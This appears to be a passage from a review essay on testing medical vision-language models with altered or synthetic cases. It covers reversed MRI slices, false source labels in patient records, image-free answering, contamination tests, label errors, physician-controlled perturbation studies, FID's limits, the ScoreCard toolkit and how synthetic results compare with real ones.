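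Reversing the T2 slices changed 13 of GPT-5.4's diagnoses, and about ten of those went from wrong to right. These corrections are not very reassuring, because the model was right only about half the time before the reversal. Some changes may also be ordinary variation between runs, since the study compared each new answer with a single original one, although Khoramfar and colleagues used the setting that keeps such variation lowest. They also reversed scans from 100 patients in a public collection, with a different diagnostic task, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen changed between 8% and 26% of their diagnoses.

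The models also had to identify which side of the brain the lesion was on. Reversing the stack does not mirror any of the images, so the answer should stay the same. On T1CE scans, it changed in 10.0% of cases for Gemini, 18.4% for Qwen, 22.1% for GPT-5.4 and 64.3% for MedGemma.

MedGemma has the worst figure, but nearly all of its changes were to "cannot determine", which a surgeon would much prefer to the wrong side. It swapped left and right in 3.6% of cases, compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.4. MedGemma's percentages appear to be based on only 28 scans.

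In a final test, the researchers removed every slice that showed tumour or swelling. A neuroradiologist who reviewed 30 of these reduced scans, without knowing the diagnoses, answered "unsure" every time. On T1CE scans, MedGemma still named a type of tumour in 76.1% of cases, Gemini in 58.9%, Qwen in 31.1% and GPT-5.4 in 26.7%. This is better evidence of overconfidence than the journal quizzes provide, because the models could choose "unsure" and an expert had confirmed that this was the right answer. An explicit instruction to choose "unsure" when the evidence was insufficient lowered GPT-5.4's rate only to 20.0%.

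### False labels in patient records

Text can also override an image that the model does receive. In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 17 VLMs whether medical images were real or AI-generated. The test set contained 1,200 real chest X-rays and skin images and an AI-edited version of each. Each image came with a short patient record, and the researchers changed only the record's "Source" field.

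Listing the source of real images as "Edited by Nano Banana" in their records lowered accuracy by 61.1 points on average. MedGemma-27B's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 0.0% on one set of chest X-rays. A vaguer label, "AI-preprocessed", had a weaker effect, and "Hospital" made little difference on real images. On edited images, the Nano Banana label raised accuracy by about 60 points, but only because the label was true.

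Believing the record can be reasonable, because the prompt asked the models to weigh all the evidence, and a note that someone edited the image is strong evidence if the record is reliable. The 61-point fall therefore measures trust in the record more than an inability to read the image. However, the models also had to give a second verdict based on the image alone. The medical models often changed that verdict along with the first, which is a clear fault because the image was the same.

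Telling MedGemma to ignore the field corrected only 1.8% to 28.3% of the affected answers, depending on the dataset. Chiu and colleagues had more success with a procedure that replaces suspicious fields with "Unknown", checks whether the answer changes, and asks for a verdict without the record. It corrected at least 99.2% of MedGemma's affected answers. But the result does not show that the procedure can catch fakes, because those images were all real and a model that called every image real would have scored 100%.

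### Explaining a correct answer without the image

These tests are easy to build because they need no image generator and can mostly reuse existing labels. Their results are harder to interpret, because a correct answer without the image can come from luck, sound use of the text, a giveaway in the question, or memory of a leaked test item.

Luck matters most when testers use the results to filter a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image, which removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, a set with five options per question. Three models guessing independently would already remove

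1 − 0.8³ = 49%.

Asking each question several times, with the options reordered each time, would separate most lucky guesses from answers a model can reliably reach.

To check whether a model uses the text soundly, testers can ask doctors to answer the question without the image. If the doctors can, the question does not need the image, and answering without it is not a fault in the model. Testers can also remove the inputs one at a time. Across six benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that open models averaged 62.6% with all inputs, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. The wording of the question contributed about 24 points to the score without images, and some of that is proper clinical reasoning. They note that the same detail can be essential in one question and a giveaway in another, so experts have to judge each question individually.

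Training a small text-only model on a benchmark's training set can expose unnoticed clues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues did this with ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions. Without receiving any images, their model beat the commercial VLMs on unseen questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying language model was released a year before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. The trained model had probably learned patterns in how the questions and options were written.

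Reading a model's explanation is a poor way to check whether it used the image. In their sixth test, Gu and colleagues found correct answers supported by descriptions of features that were not in the image, and early misreadings that the later reasoning made worse. Their examples do not show how common these faults are. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. Scoring the reasoning against a checklist may work better. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), replacing images with blanks reduced accuracy by roughly 25% and the reasoning score by 30 to 51%.

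For leaked questions, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, used the order of the questions in the published file. A model that saw the file in training may assign a higher probability to that order than to a shuffled one. They compared it with 10,000 shuffles:

p = (1 + shuffles at least as probable as the published order) ÷ 10,001.

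A small p-value suggests a leak. The test flagged all five medical and general VLMs on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, the source of many questions in the image-corruption tests. A leak is the likely explanation, because the test did not flag BLIP-2, an older model with no medical training. On another benchmark, PathVQA, the test flagged one VLM and also BLIP-2, so the arrangement of the file probably caused that result. The test found no sign of a leak on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions.

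The order test requires the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which most commercial models do not provide. For those models, testers can use new questions or private images. Chiu and colleagues included 200 private X-rays of children partly for this reason, and the false source label hurt performance about as much on these as on the public images.

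## How can one tell whether a synthetic case is a fair test?

A wrong answer on a synthetic case counts against a model only if the case meets three requirements:

1. The tester knows the correct answer after the change.
2. The case could occur in practice.
3. The change altered only what the tester intended.

A case can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third. In the amlodipine vignette, deleting the drug's name leaves the correct answer unclear, and mistyping half the letters produces a note that nobody would send. A program that should change only the patient's sex might also rewrite the note in lay language. The answer is then known and the note is plausible, but if the model fails, the tester can't tell which change caused the failure.

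Most methods address one requirement better than the others. MedFuzz's rule that the attacker must not change the correct answer addresses the first, the plausibility ratings that Peng and colleagues collected the second, and RadEdit's masks the third. Unintended changes are easy to overlook in text. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) gives an example of a rewording that changed the names of diagnostic tests and some terms in the answers, which can stop a model from matching the question to its options.

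### How wrong labels imitate fragility

Suppose a model is right on 90% of valid cases, 7% of the altered cases carry a wrong label, and the model's answer matches a wrong label 5% of the time. Its measured accuracy is

0.93 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.05 ≈ 0.84.

The model seems to have lost six points, but the whole drop is an error of the test. In general,

false drop = share of wrong labels × (accuracy on valid cases − chance of matching a wrong label).

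Label errors lower the scores of more accurate models more, so they can make a strong model look more fragile than a weak one. With the same labels, a model that is right on only 60% of valid cases would lose about four points. The formula assumes that all the original labels were correct. If some were wrong, only the additional label errors cause a false drop.

Physicians working with Pan and colleagues rejected 14% of the questions to which an agent had added options. If every rejected question had a wrong label, a model with 90% accuracy would seem to lose 12 points.

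Some edits change the correct answer less often than one might expect. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians reviewed 197 exam questions after edits such as adding a "not", changing the patient's age or turning "mild" into "severe". For 98.5% of the questions, neither clinician thought the correct answer had clearly changed. In one example, a question about preventing acute mountain sickness became a question about the chronic form, and the original answer, acetazolamide, was arguably still the best of the four options. A model that keeps its answer after such an edit is therefore usually right to do so.

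The 98.5% figure is generous because it includes questions that a clinician found ambiguous. The two clinicians also disagreed about whether the altered questions were valid, with one rejecting 5.6% and the other 26.9%. If every invalid question had a wrong label, the false drop for the 90% model would be 5 points by one clinician's judgement and 23 by the other's. The true effect is probably much smaller, since most of the questions still had a defensible answer. Still, the clinicians disagreed enough to show that a single reviewer is not sufficient.

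Reviewing every case takes a lot of work, so testers often check a sample. For *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context*, a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 items. The sample left out the Chinese part of the benchmark because some reviewers could not read it. A sample of 89 is enough to catch a badly broken test but gives only a rough error rate. If reviewers found 6 wrong labels among the 89, the true share could be between 3% and 14%, and the false drop for the 90% model could be between 3 and 12 points.

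An automated check takes less human effort, but it has to test whether the label is still correct. *Toward Revealing Nuanced Biases in Medical LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt to get scores for factual consistency, clinical relevance and coherence. An altered question can score well on all three and still have the wrong label. For example, replacing amlodipine with amiloride leaves a clear and plausible question with a different answer.

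### MedPerturb: clinicians change their decisions too

If a model changes its advice after an edit, it has made a mistake only if a good clinician would have given the same advice both times. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, therefore gave the same altered texts to people and to models. They started from 200 vignettes:

- 50 summaries of cancer patients, each with a message from the patient
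- 50 health questions from Reddit
- 100 exam-style and dermatology cases.

Language models rewrote each of the first 100 vignettes in four ways: with the patient's sex swapped, with the patient's sex removed, with hedging words such as "maybe", and with dramatic language. They turned each of the other 100 into a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient, then summarized that conversation. With the originals, this made 800 texts.

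Three people read each text and answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. This gave 7,200 human decisions. The human readers were 36 medical students, though the paper calls them clinicians. Four models, all now old (GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med), answered every question three times, which gave 28,800 decisions.

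The students changed their decisions most when they were given a conversation or summary instead of a written case. After reading summaries, they recommended self-care over 30% more often and tests or other resources 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed.

This does not mean the models are more reliable than the students, because the rewrites changed the content. In one published example, the original case describes a 45-year-old man with an itchy rash on his face. The version rewritten as a conversation leaves out his age and sex and adds that he has no known allergies. A reader who changes a decision after such a rewrite may be responding sensibly to different information.

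Gourabathina and colleagues also conclude that changes of sex and tone affected the models more than the students. This result is weaker than it looks because they measured stability with mutual information, which is how much the answer before an edit reveals about the answer after it. This measure is always low when nearly all the answers are the same. With natural logarithms, a model that recommends self-care in 2% of cases and never changes its answer scores 0.10. A group that recommends it in half of the cases and changes one answer in five scores 0.19, so the less stable group gets the better score. Most of the models recommended self-care very rarely, and their low scores may reflect that more than any instability.

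The paper's appendix also suggests that the students responded to tone. On the original cancer messages, the students' majority answer about self-care matched the models' majority answer in 38% of cases. After the dramatic rewrite, the two matched in 94%. Since most of the models almost never recommended self-care for these patients, most of the change must have come from students recommending it less often. One patient on chemotherapy wrote that she felt lightheaded and almost passed out. In the dramatic version, she was also "totally freaked out" and asked whether to go to the emergency room. It seems reasonable to take that version more seriously, and a model that did so would not be wrong.

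Some of the changes in the students' decisions were probably due to chance. No student read two versions of the same case, so every comparison was between different students, who often disagreed (their Fleiss' kappa was between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A second group of students reading the unaltered texts would have shown how many decisions change without any edit.

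### "Sense and Sensitivity": physicians as the control

In September 2026, much of the same team published a larger study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They collected 7,356 annotations from ten practising physicians with an average of 12 years' experience, and 226,191 responses from five models. They asked the same three questions and again changed the patient's sex or tone, but the tone edits were more restrained, adding at most one or two words per sentence. They took the majority view of three physicians who read the original text as the correct answer.

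On the original texts, GPT-4o gave the correct answer 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. The comparison favored the physicians, because each one's vote helped set the correct answer. After the dramatic rewrite, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse.

To separate model errors from real changes in the case, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after the edit. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four edits.

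| Reader | Average | Self-care | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The restriction matters most for GPT-4o. Its average drop in accuracy is 3.6 points with the restriction and about 6 points without it, judging by the accuracies reported for all cases. A tester without the physicians' answers would therefore have overstated its fragility. The restriction made almost no difference for Qwen and DeepSeek. MedGemma was the most stable model but also the least accurate on the original texts. All five models are well behind current ones.

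In one published example, the edit changed the models' advice but does not seem to have changed the care the patient needed. A cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing, and asked, "Is this a side effect of my treatment?" The hedged version said "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. The physicians recommended a visit and a test or referral for both versions. Given the hedged version, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit, test or referral.

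The restricted analysis left out between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the edit and the question. Probably not all of these edits changed the clinical picture. Changing or removing the patient's sex excluded up to 23% of cases, even though the study had already removed those where sex was medically relevant. Disagreement among physicians could explain some of these exclusions, because different physicians read each version and one different vote can reverse a majority of three. The remaining cases are not guaranteed to be equivalent either, since, as the study acknowledges, a yes-or-no decision can stay the same when the clinical details have changed.

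DeepSeek's results also point to a missing control. It lost more than 12 points after each of the four edits in the full analysis. Swapping the patient's sex lowered its accuracy on visits from 82.8% to 59.6%, but on self-care by only one point. Similar losses from such different edits suggest a common cause, which may be the rewriting itself, since GPT-4o rewrote every altered text but left the originals alone. Having GPT-4o rewrite the originals without changing sex or tone would test this.

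### Fréchet Inception Distance

Developers of image generators often rely on an automatic realism score, usually the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares a whole set of generated images with a whole set of real ones:

1. A neural network called Inception-v3, trained to classify everyday photographs, turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features.
2. Software calculates the mean of each feature in each set, and the covariances, which describe how the features vary together.
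3. It then computes the distance between the two sets,

FID = |μᵣ − μ₉|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½),

where μᵣ and Σᵣ are the means and covariances for the real images, μ₉ and Σ₉ are those for the generated ones, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance is better. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* that the calculation assumes the features follow a normal distribution. They prefer to judge a generator by whether its images improve a model trained on them. This suits images made for training, but it does not check whether each image is a valid test case.

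A raw FID is hard to interpret on its own, because even two sets of real images differ. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) therefore reports two reference distances with each score, one between two real sets of the same class and one between healthy and diseased images. Generated "diseased" images match the second reference if they are as far from the healthy images as real diseased images are. But an artefact unrelated to the disease could produce the same distance, because FID measures only the size of the difference.

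### Why realism scores miss anatomical errors

FID uses averages over the whole set, so a serious error in a few images has little effect. Suppose that one feature measures the shape of the heart, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images. If the generator deforms the heart in 1% of its images, moving the feature by 3 in each, the mean rises by 0.03 and the standard deviation by about 0.044. The contribution to FID is

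0.03² + 0.044² ≈ 0.003.

If the generator instead makes every image slightly too bright, moving a brightness feature by 0.5, the contribution is 0.25, about 90 times as large, although the brightness change may be harmless. *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* (2025) notes more generally that scores of this kind are often insensitive to the extremes of a distribution, where rare findings usually are.

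The features may also be the wrong ones, since a network trained on photographs of animals and objects may not have learned the features needed to measure a heart. *M3-Score* (2026) describes an experiment by Kelkar and colleagues in which a generator trained on simulated medical images had a good FID but did not reproduce important statistics of the individual images.

Using a network trained on medical images does not solve the problem. Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, planted known faults in sets of real lung CT scans and chest X-rays. Across 233 settings, they deformed organs, removed some kinds of case, inserted copies of other images and made other changes. No score detected every fault. Switching the feature network changed whether a score detected a fault, or how severe the fault had to be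 for the score to detect it, in 38% of CT comparisons and 61% of X-ray comparisons.

They also compared 27 CT generators. Even with features from a medical network, FID explained only 0.1% to 12% of the differences in how well the generators reproduced the volumes of the lungs, heart and aorta. The generator with the best FID produced 800 scans, and a separate detector flagged 625 of them as possible copies of training scans. It flagged 374 from a generator ranked 22nd on FID.

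Seyfarth and colleagues also describe earlier work by Deo and colleagues on brain scans, in which some scores missed local changes to the anatomy and some improved when rare anatomical groups were removed. A developer who picks a generator by such a score could choose one that leaves out the cases a test set most needs.

Measuring the anatomy directly is more informative. *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (2025) uses FID but also compares organs in synthetic and real CT scans, and reports average correlations of 0.911 for volume and 0.956 for position. However, a correlation cannot reveal a uniform error, because it would still be 1 if every synthetic organ were 10% too large.

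### The ScoreCard toolkit

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have built ScoreCard, a free toolkit that checks more than realism. *Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026) describes the toolkit, which follows seven criteria proposed in *Scorecards for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (2024).

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Congruence | How closely the synthetic features match the real ones |
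| Coverage | How much of the variety in the real data the synthetic data include |
| Constraint | Whether images respect anatomical, geometric or clinical limits |
| Completeness | Whether the necessary information, such as the patient's age, is present |
| Consistency | Whether completeness is similar across groups of patients |
| Comprehension | How well the developers documented the data and their intended use |
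| Compliance | Whether the data meet regulations and institutional policies |

The toolkit calculates numbers for the first five, uses a checklist for comprehension, and leaves compliance to whoever provides the data. ScoreCard does not combine the results into one grade, and the researchers set no pass mark because the right threshold depends on how the data will be used.

Constraint comes closest to asking whether a case could occur in practice. For N synthetic images and K constraints, the constraint violation rate is

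CVR = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₖ I(sᵢ, cₖ),

where I(sᵢ, cₖ) is 1 if image sᵢ breaks constraint cₖ and 0 if it does not. Taking the maximum means that an image counts once, however many constraints it breaks. If 8 of 160 images break at least one, the CVR is 5%.

In the pathology example, the toolkit reported violation rates of about 1% to 5% for individual features. The overall rate could be much higher. An image with a 3% chance of breaking each of ten independent constraints would have a 26% chance of breaking at least one.

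The constraints themselves are less anatomical than the definition suggests. In practice, the toolkit counts how often a synthetic feature, such as average brightness, falls outside the range of the real images. The pathology example had only 16 real images. If the range runs from the lowest to the highest of 16 values, a new real image from the same source would fall outside it

2 ÷ 17 ≈ 12%

of the time for any one feature. The synthetic images did better than that, probably because the generator worked from outlines of the cell nuclei in those same 16 images. A low violation rate therefore shows that the synthetic images resemble the reference set, and a realistic image of rare anatomy could count as a violation.

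Kahaki and colleagues tried the toolkit on three kinds of image. Better results have higher cosine similarity and overlap, and lower values for the two distances.

| Synthetic data | Cosine similarity | Jensen-Shannon distance | Earth mover's distance | Overlap with real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology, roughly trained generator | 0.311 | 0.555 | 0.274 | 0.231 |
| Pathology, fine-tuned generator | 0.803 | 0.132 | 0.135 | 0.650 |
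| Mammography, trained on Vietnamese data | 0.784 | 0.171 | 0.082 | 0.410 |
| Mammography, trained on Swedish data | 0.902 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.758 |
| Head CT with contrast agent, simulated | 0.032 | 0.956 | 0.346 | Low |

Fine-tuning clearly helped in pathology. But the synthetic data in the sample report lacked about 44% of the accompanying information, while the real data lacked 12%, and no realism score would have revealed that difference.

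The researchers compared both mammography sets with American images. The set from the generator trained on Swedish data matched them better, and the researchers suggest that regional differences may explain the limited variety in the other set. But the two generators were also of different types, so country of origin may not be the reason.

The simulated head CT scans did worst. They came from a digital model of one head, with variations in the arteries, and a program that simulates the physics of a scanner. The real scans varied far more because they came from 1,800 examinations on machines from several manufacturers. The comparison used only average brightness, a very narrow basis for judging a head scan. A second simulated set, without contrast agent, had almost no similarity to the real scans, partly by design, since the real patients had all received contrast.

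The researchers built the anatomy in the simulated scans themselves, so they know where every artery is. ScoreCard does not measure this advantage. None of its seven dimensions directly checks whether each image matches its label, or whether an edit changed anything it was not meant to. Testers still need experts to check the labels, and they need to compare each edited image with its original. Kahaki and colleagues are still studying whether good scores predict how well a dataset works for training or testing a model.

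## Do results on synthetic images match results on real ones?

A model's score on a thousand synthetic images may be a poor predictor of its performance on real ones, even if every image has the right label, looks plausible and differs from its original in only one way. To check, testers have to run the same models on both synthetic and real images. Few medical studies have done this, and they measured different kinds of agreement.

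### Weaknesses, rankings and sizes

Suppose three models lose 4, 8 and 12 points of accuracy on X-rays from a new scanner, mainly because its images are noisier. On X-rays with simulated noise, they lose 12, 24 and 36 points. The simulation reveals the right weakness and ranks the models correctly, but it triples every loss. If the models had instead lost 12, 8 and 4 points on the simulated noise, the average loss would match the real one, but the ranking would be reversed.

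Results on synthetic images can therefore match results on real ones in which weaknesses they reveal, in how they rank models or patient groups, or in the size of the errors. Researchers often report the correlation between the two sets of results, which is 1 in the first example, but this is evidence about ranking and not about the size of the errors.

### Corruptions and real shifts in everyday photographs

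The first large comparison used image classifiers that take no text. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial changes to pixels. The real ones included ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

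More accurate classifiers usually do better on every test, which can make two tests seem to agree when they have little else in common. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues worked out how well a classifier should do on the shifted images given its accuracy on the ordinary ones, using 78 classifiers with no special training for robustness. They then calculated

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy expected from the ordinary test.

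For example, if classifiers that score 80% on ordinary photographs typically score 68% on the new ones, a classifier that scores 80% on the ordinary photographs and 71% on the new ones has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

Among classifiers with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial pixel changes, the correlation was −0.05. Many classifiers handled simulated damage better without improving on the new photographs.

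Accuracy under some single corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness on the new datasets better than the average over all corruptions did. But classifiers trained on either of these two corruptions were not much more robust on those datasets. A corruption can apparently help predict a real weakness even when the two have different causes.

Accuracy on the original ImageNet test was a far better guide. Among classifiers without robustness training, it predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and on ObjectNet nearly as well (r² = 0.95). A synthetic test of medical models should therefore have to predict performance on real images better than accuracy on an ordinary test does, since a hospital that only wants to rank models may learn as much from the ordinary test.

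Taori and colleagues also found that real images can give a misleading estimate of how much accuracy drops if testers select them by a model's failures. Another group had built ImageNet-A from photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on it, but among stronger ones, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Much of the set's difficulty was therefore specific to ResNet-50 and similar classifiers.

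### Which corruptions predict real shifts better?

An average over corruptions depends on which ones the tester includes. For instance, three of MedFM-Robust's twelve general perturbations are kinds of noise, so noise counts three times in the average. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for a better way to choose corruptions, again using ImageNet classifiers that take no text input.

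They started with 40 corruptions and trained a classifier on each. Two corruptions overlap if training on one also makes a classifier more robust to the other. They sorted the corruptions by their pattern of overlaps, which gave six groups, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and spatial changes such as rotation. They then built thousands of small tests by picking corruptions at random from some or all of the groups. For each test, they measured how closely the accuracy drops of 21 classifiers on that test matched the same classifiers' drops on five real datasets.

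| Corruptions in the test | Mean correlation with real drops |
|---|---|
| 6, from two groups | 0.668 |
| 6, from three groups | 0.694 |
| 6, from all six groups | 0.716 |
| 12, from all six groups | 0.740 |
| 18, from all six groups | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C (15 corruptions) | 0.702 |
| ImageNet-P (sequences of slight changes) | 0.650 |

The variety of corruptions mattered more than their number. Six corruptions spread evenly over the six groups did slightly better than the fifteen in ImageNet-C. Among sets of twelve corruptions covering all six groups, the correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680 when some groups were overrepresented.

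The improvement over ImageNet-C is small, though, and did not appear on every dataset. On ImageNetV2, the 18-corruption tests had a correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.857 for ImageNet-C and 0.920 for ImageNet-P. With only 21 classifiers, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.89, so a different choice of classifiers might have changed the order of the benchmarks.

The correlations are also much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues reported, mostly because the two teams measured different things. Laugros and colleagues compared raw drops in accuracy. Their classifiers ranged from the small ResNet-18 to a very large model trained on extra data. Stronger classifiers tend to lose less accuracy on every kind of shifted image, so some of the agreement between synthetic and real drops probably comes from general strength. A medical study that reports a high correlation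 without adjusting for clean accuracy has the same problem.

### Added and real artefacts in VLM tests

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested VLMs on both simulated and real defects. For the simulated defects, they used 200 brain MRI scans, 200 chest X-rays and 200 optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which are cross-sections of the retina. Half of each set showed disease. They added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation, at a weak level that left the image readable and at a strong level meant to make it useless for diagnosis. The models were GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP, all now old. BiomedCLIP gives only probabilities for fixed categories, not text answers.

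Average accuracy on the unaltered images was 64.5% for MRI, 60.2% for OCT and 60.4% for X-rays. Weak artefacts lowered it by 3.3%, 9.1% and 10.5% in relative terms, or only about 2, 5 and 6 percentage points. But a model that called every image healthy would have scored 50%, and on X-rays the models lost more than half of their lead over that score.

The averages combine gains and losses in accuracy. Noise lowered BiomedCLIP's accuracy on X-rays by 38.5%, to 46.6%. Cropping the MRI scans raised the newer Claude's accuracy by 13.3%, perhaps because it removed empty background. Uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MRI by 8.9%, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model refused fewer questions. They counted refusals and replies that only mentioned poor image quality as wrong answers, which lowered a model's accuracy even when a request for a better image was sensible.

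The test of real defects used colour photographs of the back of the eye from 147 hospitals in China. One group contained 100 sharp photographs, and a second contained 100 that were poor but readable. Half the photographs in each of these two groups showed diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. A third group contained 100 photographs that eye specialists had judged too poor to grade.

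Most models were less accurate on the poor photographs than on the sharp ones, as they had been with simulated artefacts. On both X-rays and eye photographs, the Claude models detected more of the diseased cases when the images were worse, but their accuracy did not improve, probably because they mistook artefacts for signs of disease. This similarity is fairly good evidence that the simulation revealed a real weakness in those models.

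MedGemma's results match less well. On unaltered images from the simulated tests, it called most cases normal, and on X-rays with weak artefacts it missed more disease than any other model. On the poor-quality eye photographs, it made the opposite mistake. Its specificity, the share of healthy eyes it called healthy, fell by 77.5%, and its accuracy fell by 41%. It also flagged 78% of the ungradable photographs as poor, whereas the models' average rates for strong simulated artefacts were 12% to 19%. A developer relying on the simulated X-rays would have expected MedGemma to miss disease rather than raise false alarms.

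This comparison cannot show whether simulated artefacts are realistic, because the type of image and the disease differed as well as the artefacts. The sharp and poor photographs also came from different patients. Cataracts, for example, blur photographs of the retina, so patients with poor photographs may be older or have more eye disease. With 100 photographs in each group, a difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

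Repeat scans would allow a more direct test. When a patient moves during an MRI scan, staff often scan again, producing a blurred image and a sharp one of the same person on the same day. A tester could add simulated motion to the sharp image and check whether a model makes the same mistakes on it as on the blurred one.

### Ranking patient groups on synthetic CT scans

A hospital may also want to rank patient groups by how well a classifier performs on them, for example to learn whether it does worse for women over 80 than for 50-year-old men, but its test set may contain very few women over 80. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tried to fill such gaps with generated chest CT images, which they also used for training. The classifiers they tested do not take text as input.

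They trained a diffusion model to produce single CT slices from prompts that gave the patient's age, sex and COVID-19 status. They then trained the same type of COVID-19 classifier five times on real images and tested all five on three sets:

- a large real reference, with 71,037 slices from 746 patients
- a small real test of the size a hospital might have, with 16,761 slices from 187 other patients
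- a synthetic cohort of 71,037 slices with the same mix of ages and sexes as the reference.

The question was whether the synthetic cohort or the small real test came closer to the reference. For ranking, Ibrahim and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a group's two ranks and n is the number of groups. They had ten groups by age and sex but could rank only seven. With seven groups, a single swap between neighbours lowers ρ from 1.00 to 0.96.

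| Comparison with the large reference | Synthetic cohort | Small real test |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, MCC | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation, recall | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Mean error in MCC, small groups | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| Mean error in MCC, large groups | 0.178 | 0.070 |

Recall is the share of COVID-19 slices that the classifier labels as COVID-19. A group is small if it has fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real test.

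The synthetic cohort ranked the seven groups in the same order as the reference, which a random ordering would do with a probability of 1 in 5,040. Its estimates were closer to the reference than the small real test's in the small groups, but their errors were about 2.5 times as large in the large groups. Although the ranking was perfect, the average error was 0.178 on a scale where the range from chance to perfect performance is 1.

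These errors did not show in the overall scores, which were high and similar on real and synthetic images. For all patients together, the classifiers had an MCC of 0.984 on the small real test set and 0.949 on a synthetic set of the same size. Their AUROC was almost identical, at 0.9996 and 0.9985.

Part of the overall gap came from the cut-off above which a classifier reports COVID-19. In a second comparison, replacing the default cut-off of 0.5 with one chosen on separate real images reduced the gap in MCC from 0.047 to 0.026. Choosing the cut-off on the synthetic images reduced the gap further, but Ibrahim and colleagues rightly advise against this because it hides some of the mismatch that the comparison is meant to measure.

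### The generator had seen most of the reference

The perfect ranking has a serious flaw. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the generator on a set of 62,829 real slices. They later combined this set with 24,969 slices chosen to include more patients from small groups, and divided the total at random, by patient, into the large reference and the small real test. Even if every one of the added slices had gone into the reference, at least

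71,037 − 24,969 = 46,068

of its slices came from the generator's training data. That is 65% of the reference, and an even split would make it about 72%.

The small real test had no such advantage, because none of its patients were in the reference. If some elderly women in the reference had scans that were unusually hard to classify, the generator could have learned to produce similar scans, and elderly women would then rank low in the synthetic cohort for the same reason as in the reference.

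The generator was also trained on 62,829 labelled slices, more than the method's intended users would have. A hospital with that many could test its classifier on them directly. A fair trial would train the generator on patients who appear in neither real set, and preferably on no more data than a hospital with a small test set would have.

The flaw favours the synthetic cohort, so the good results need confirmation more than the bad ones. The large errors in the well-represented groups are quite credible because they occurred even though the generator had trained on most of the reference.

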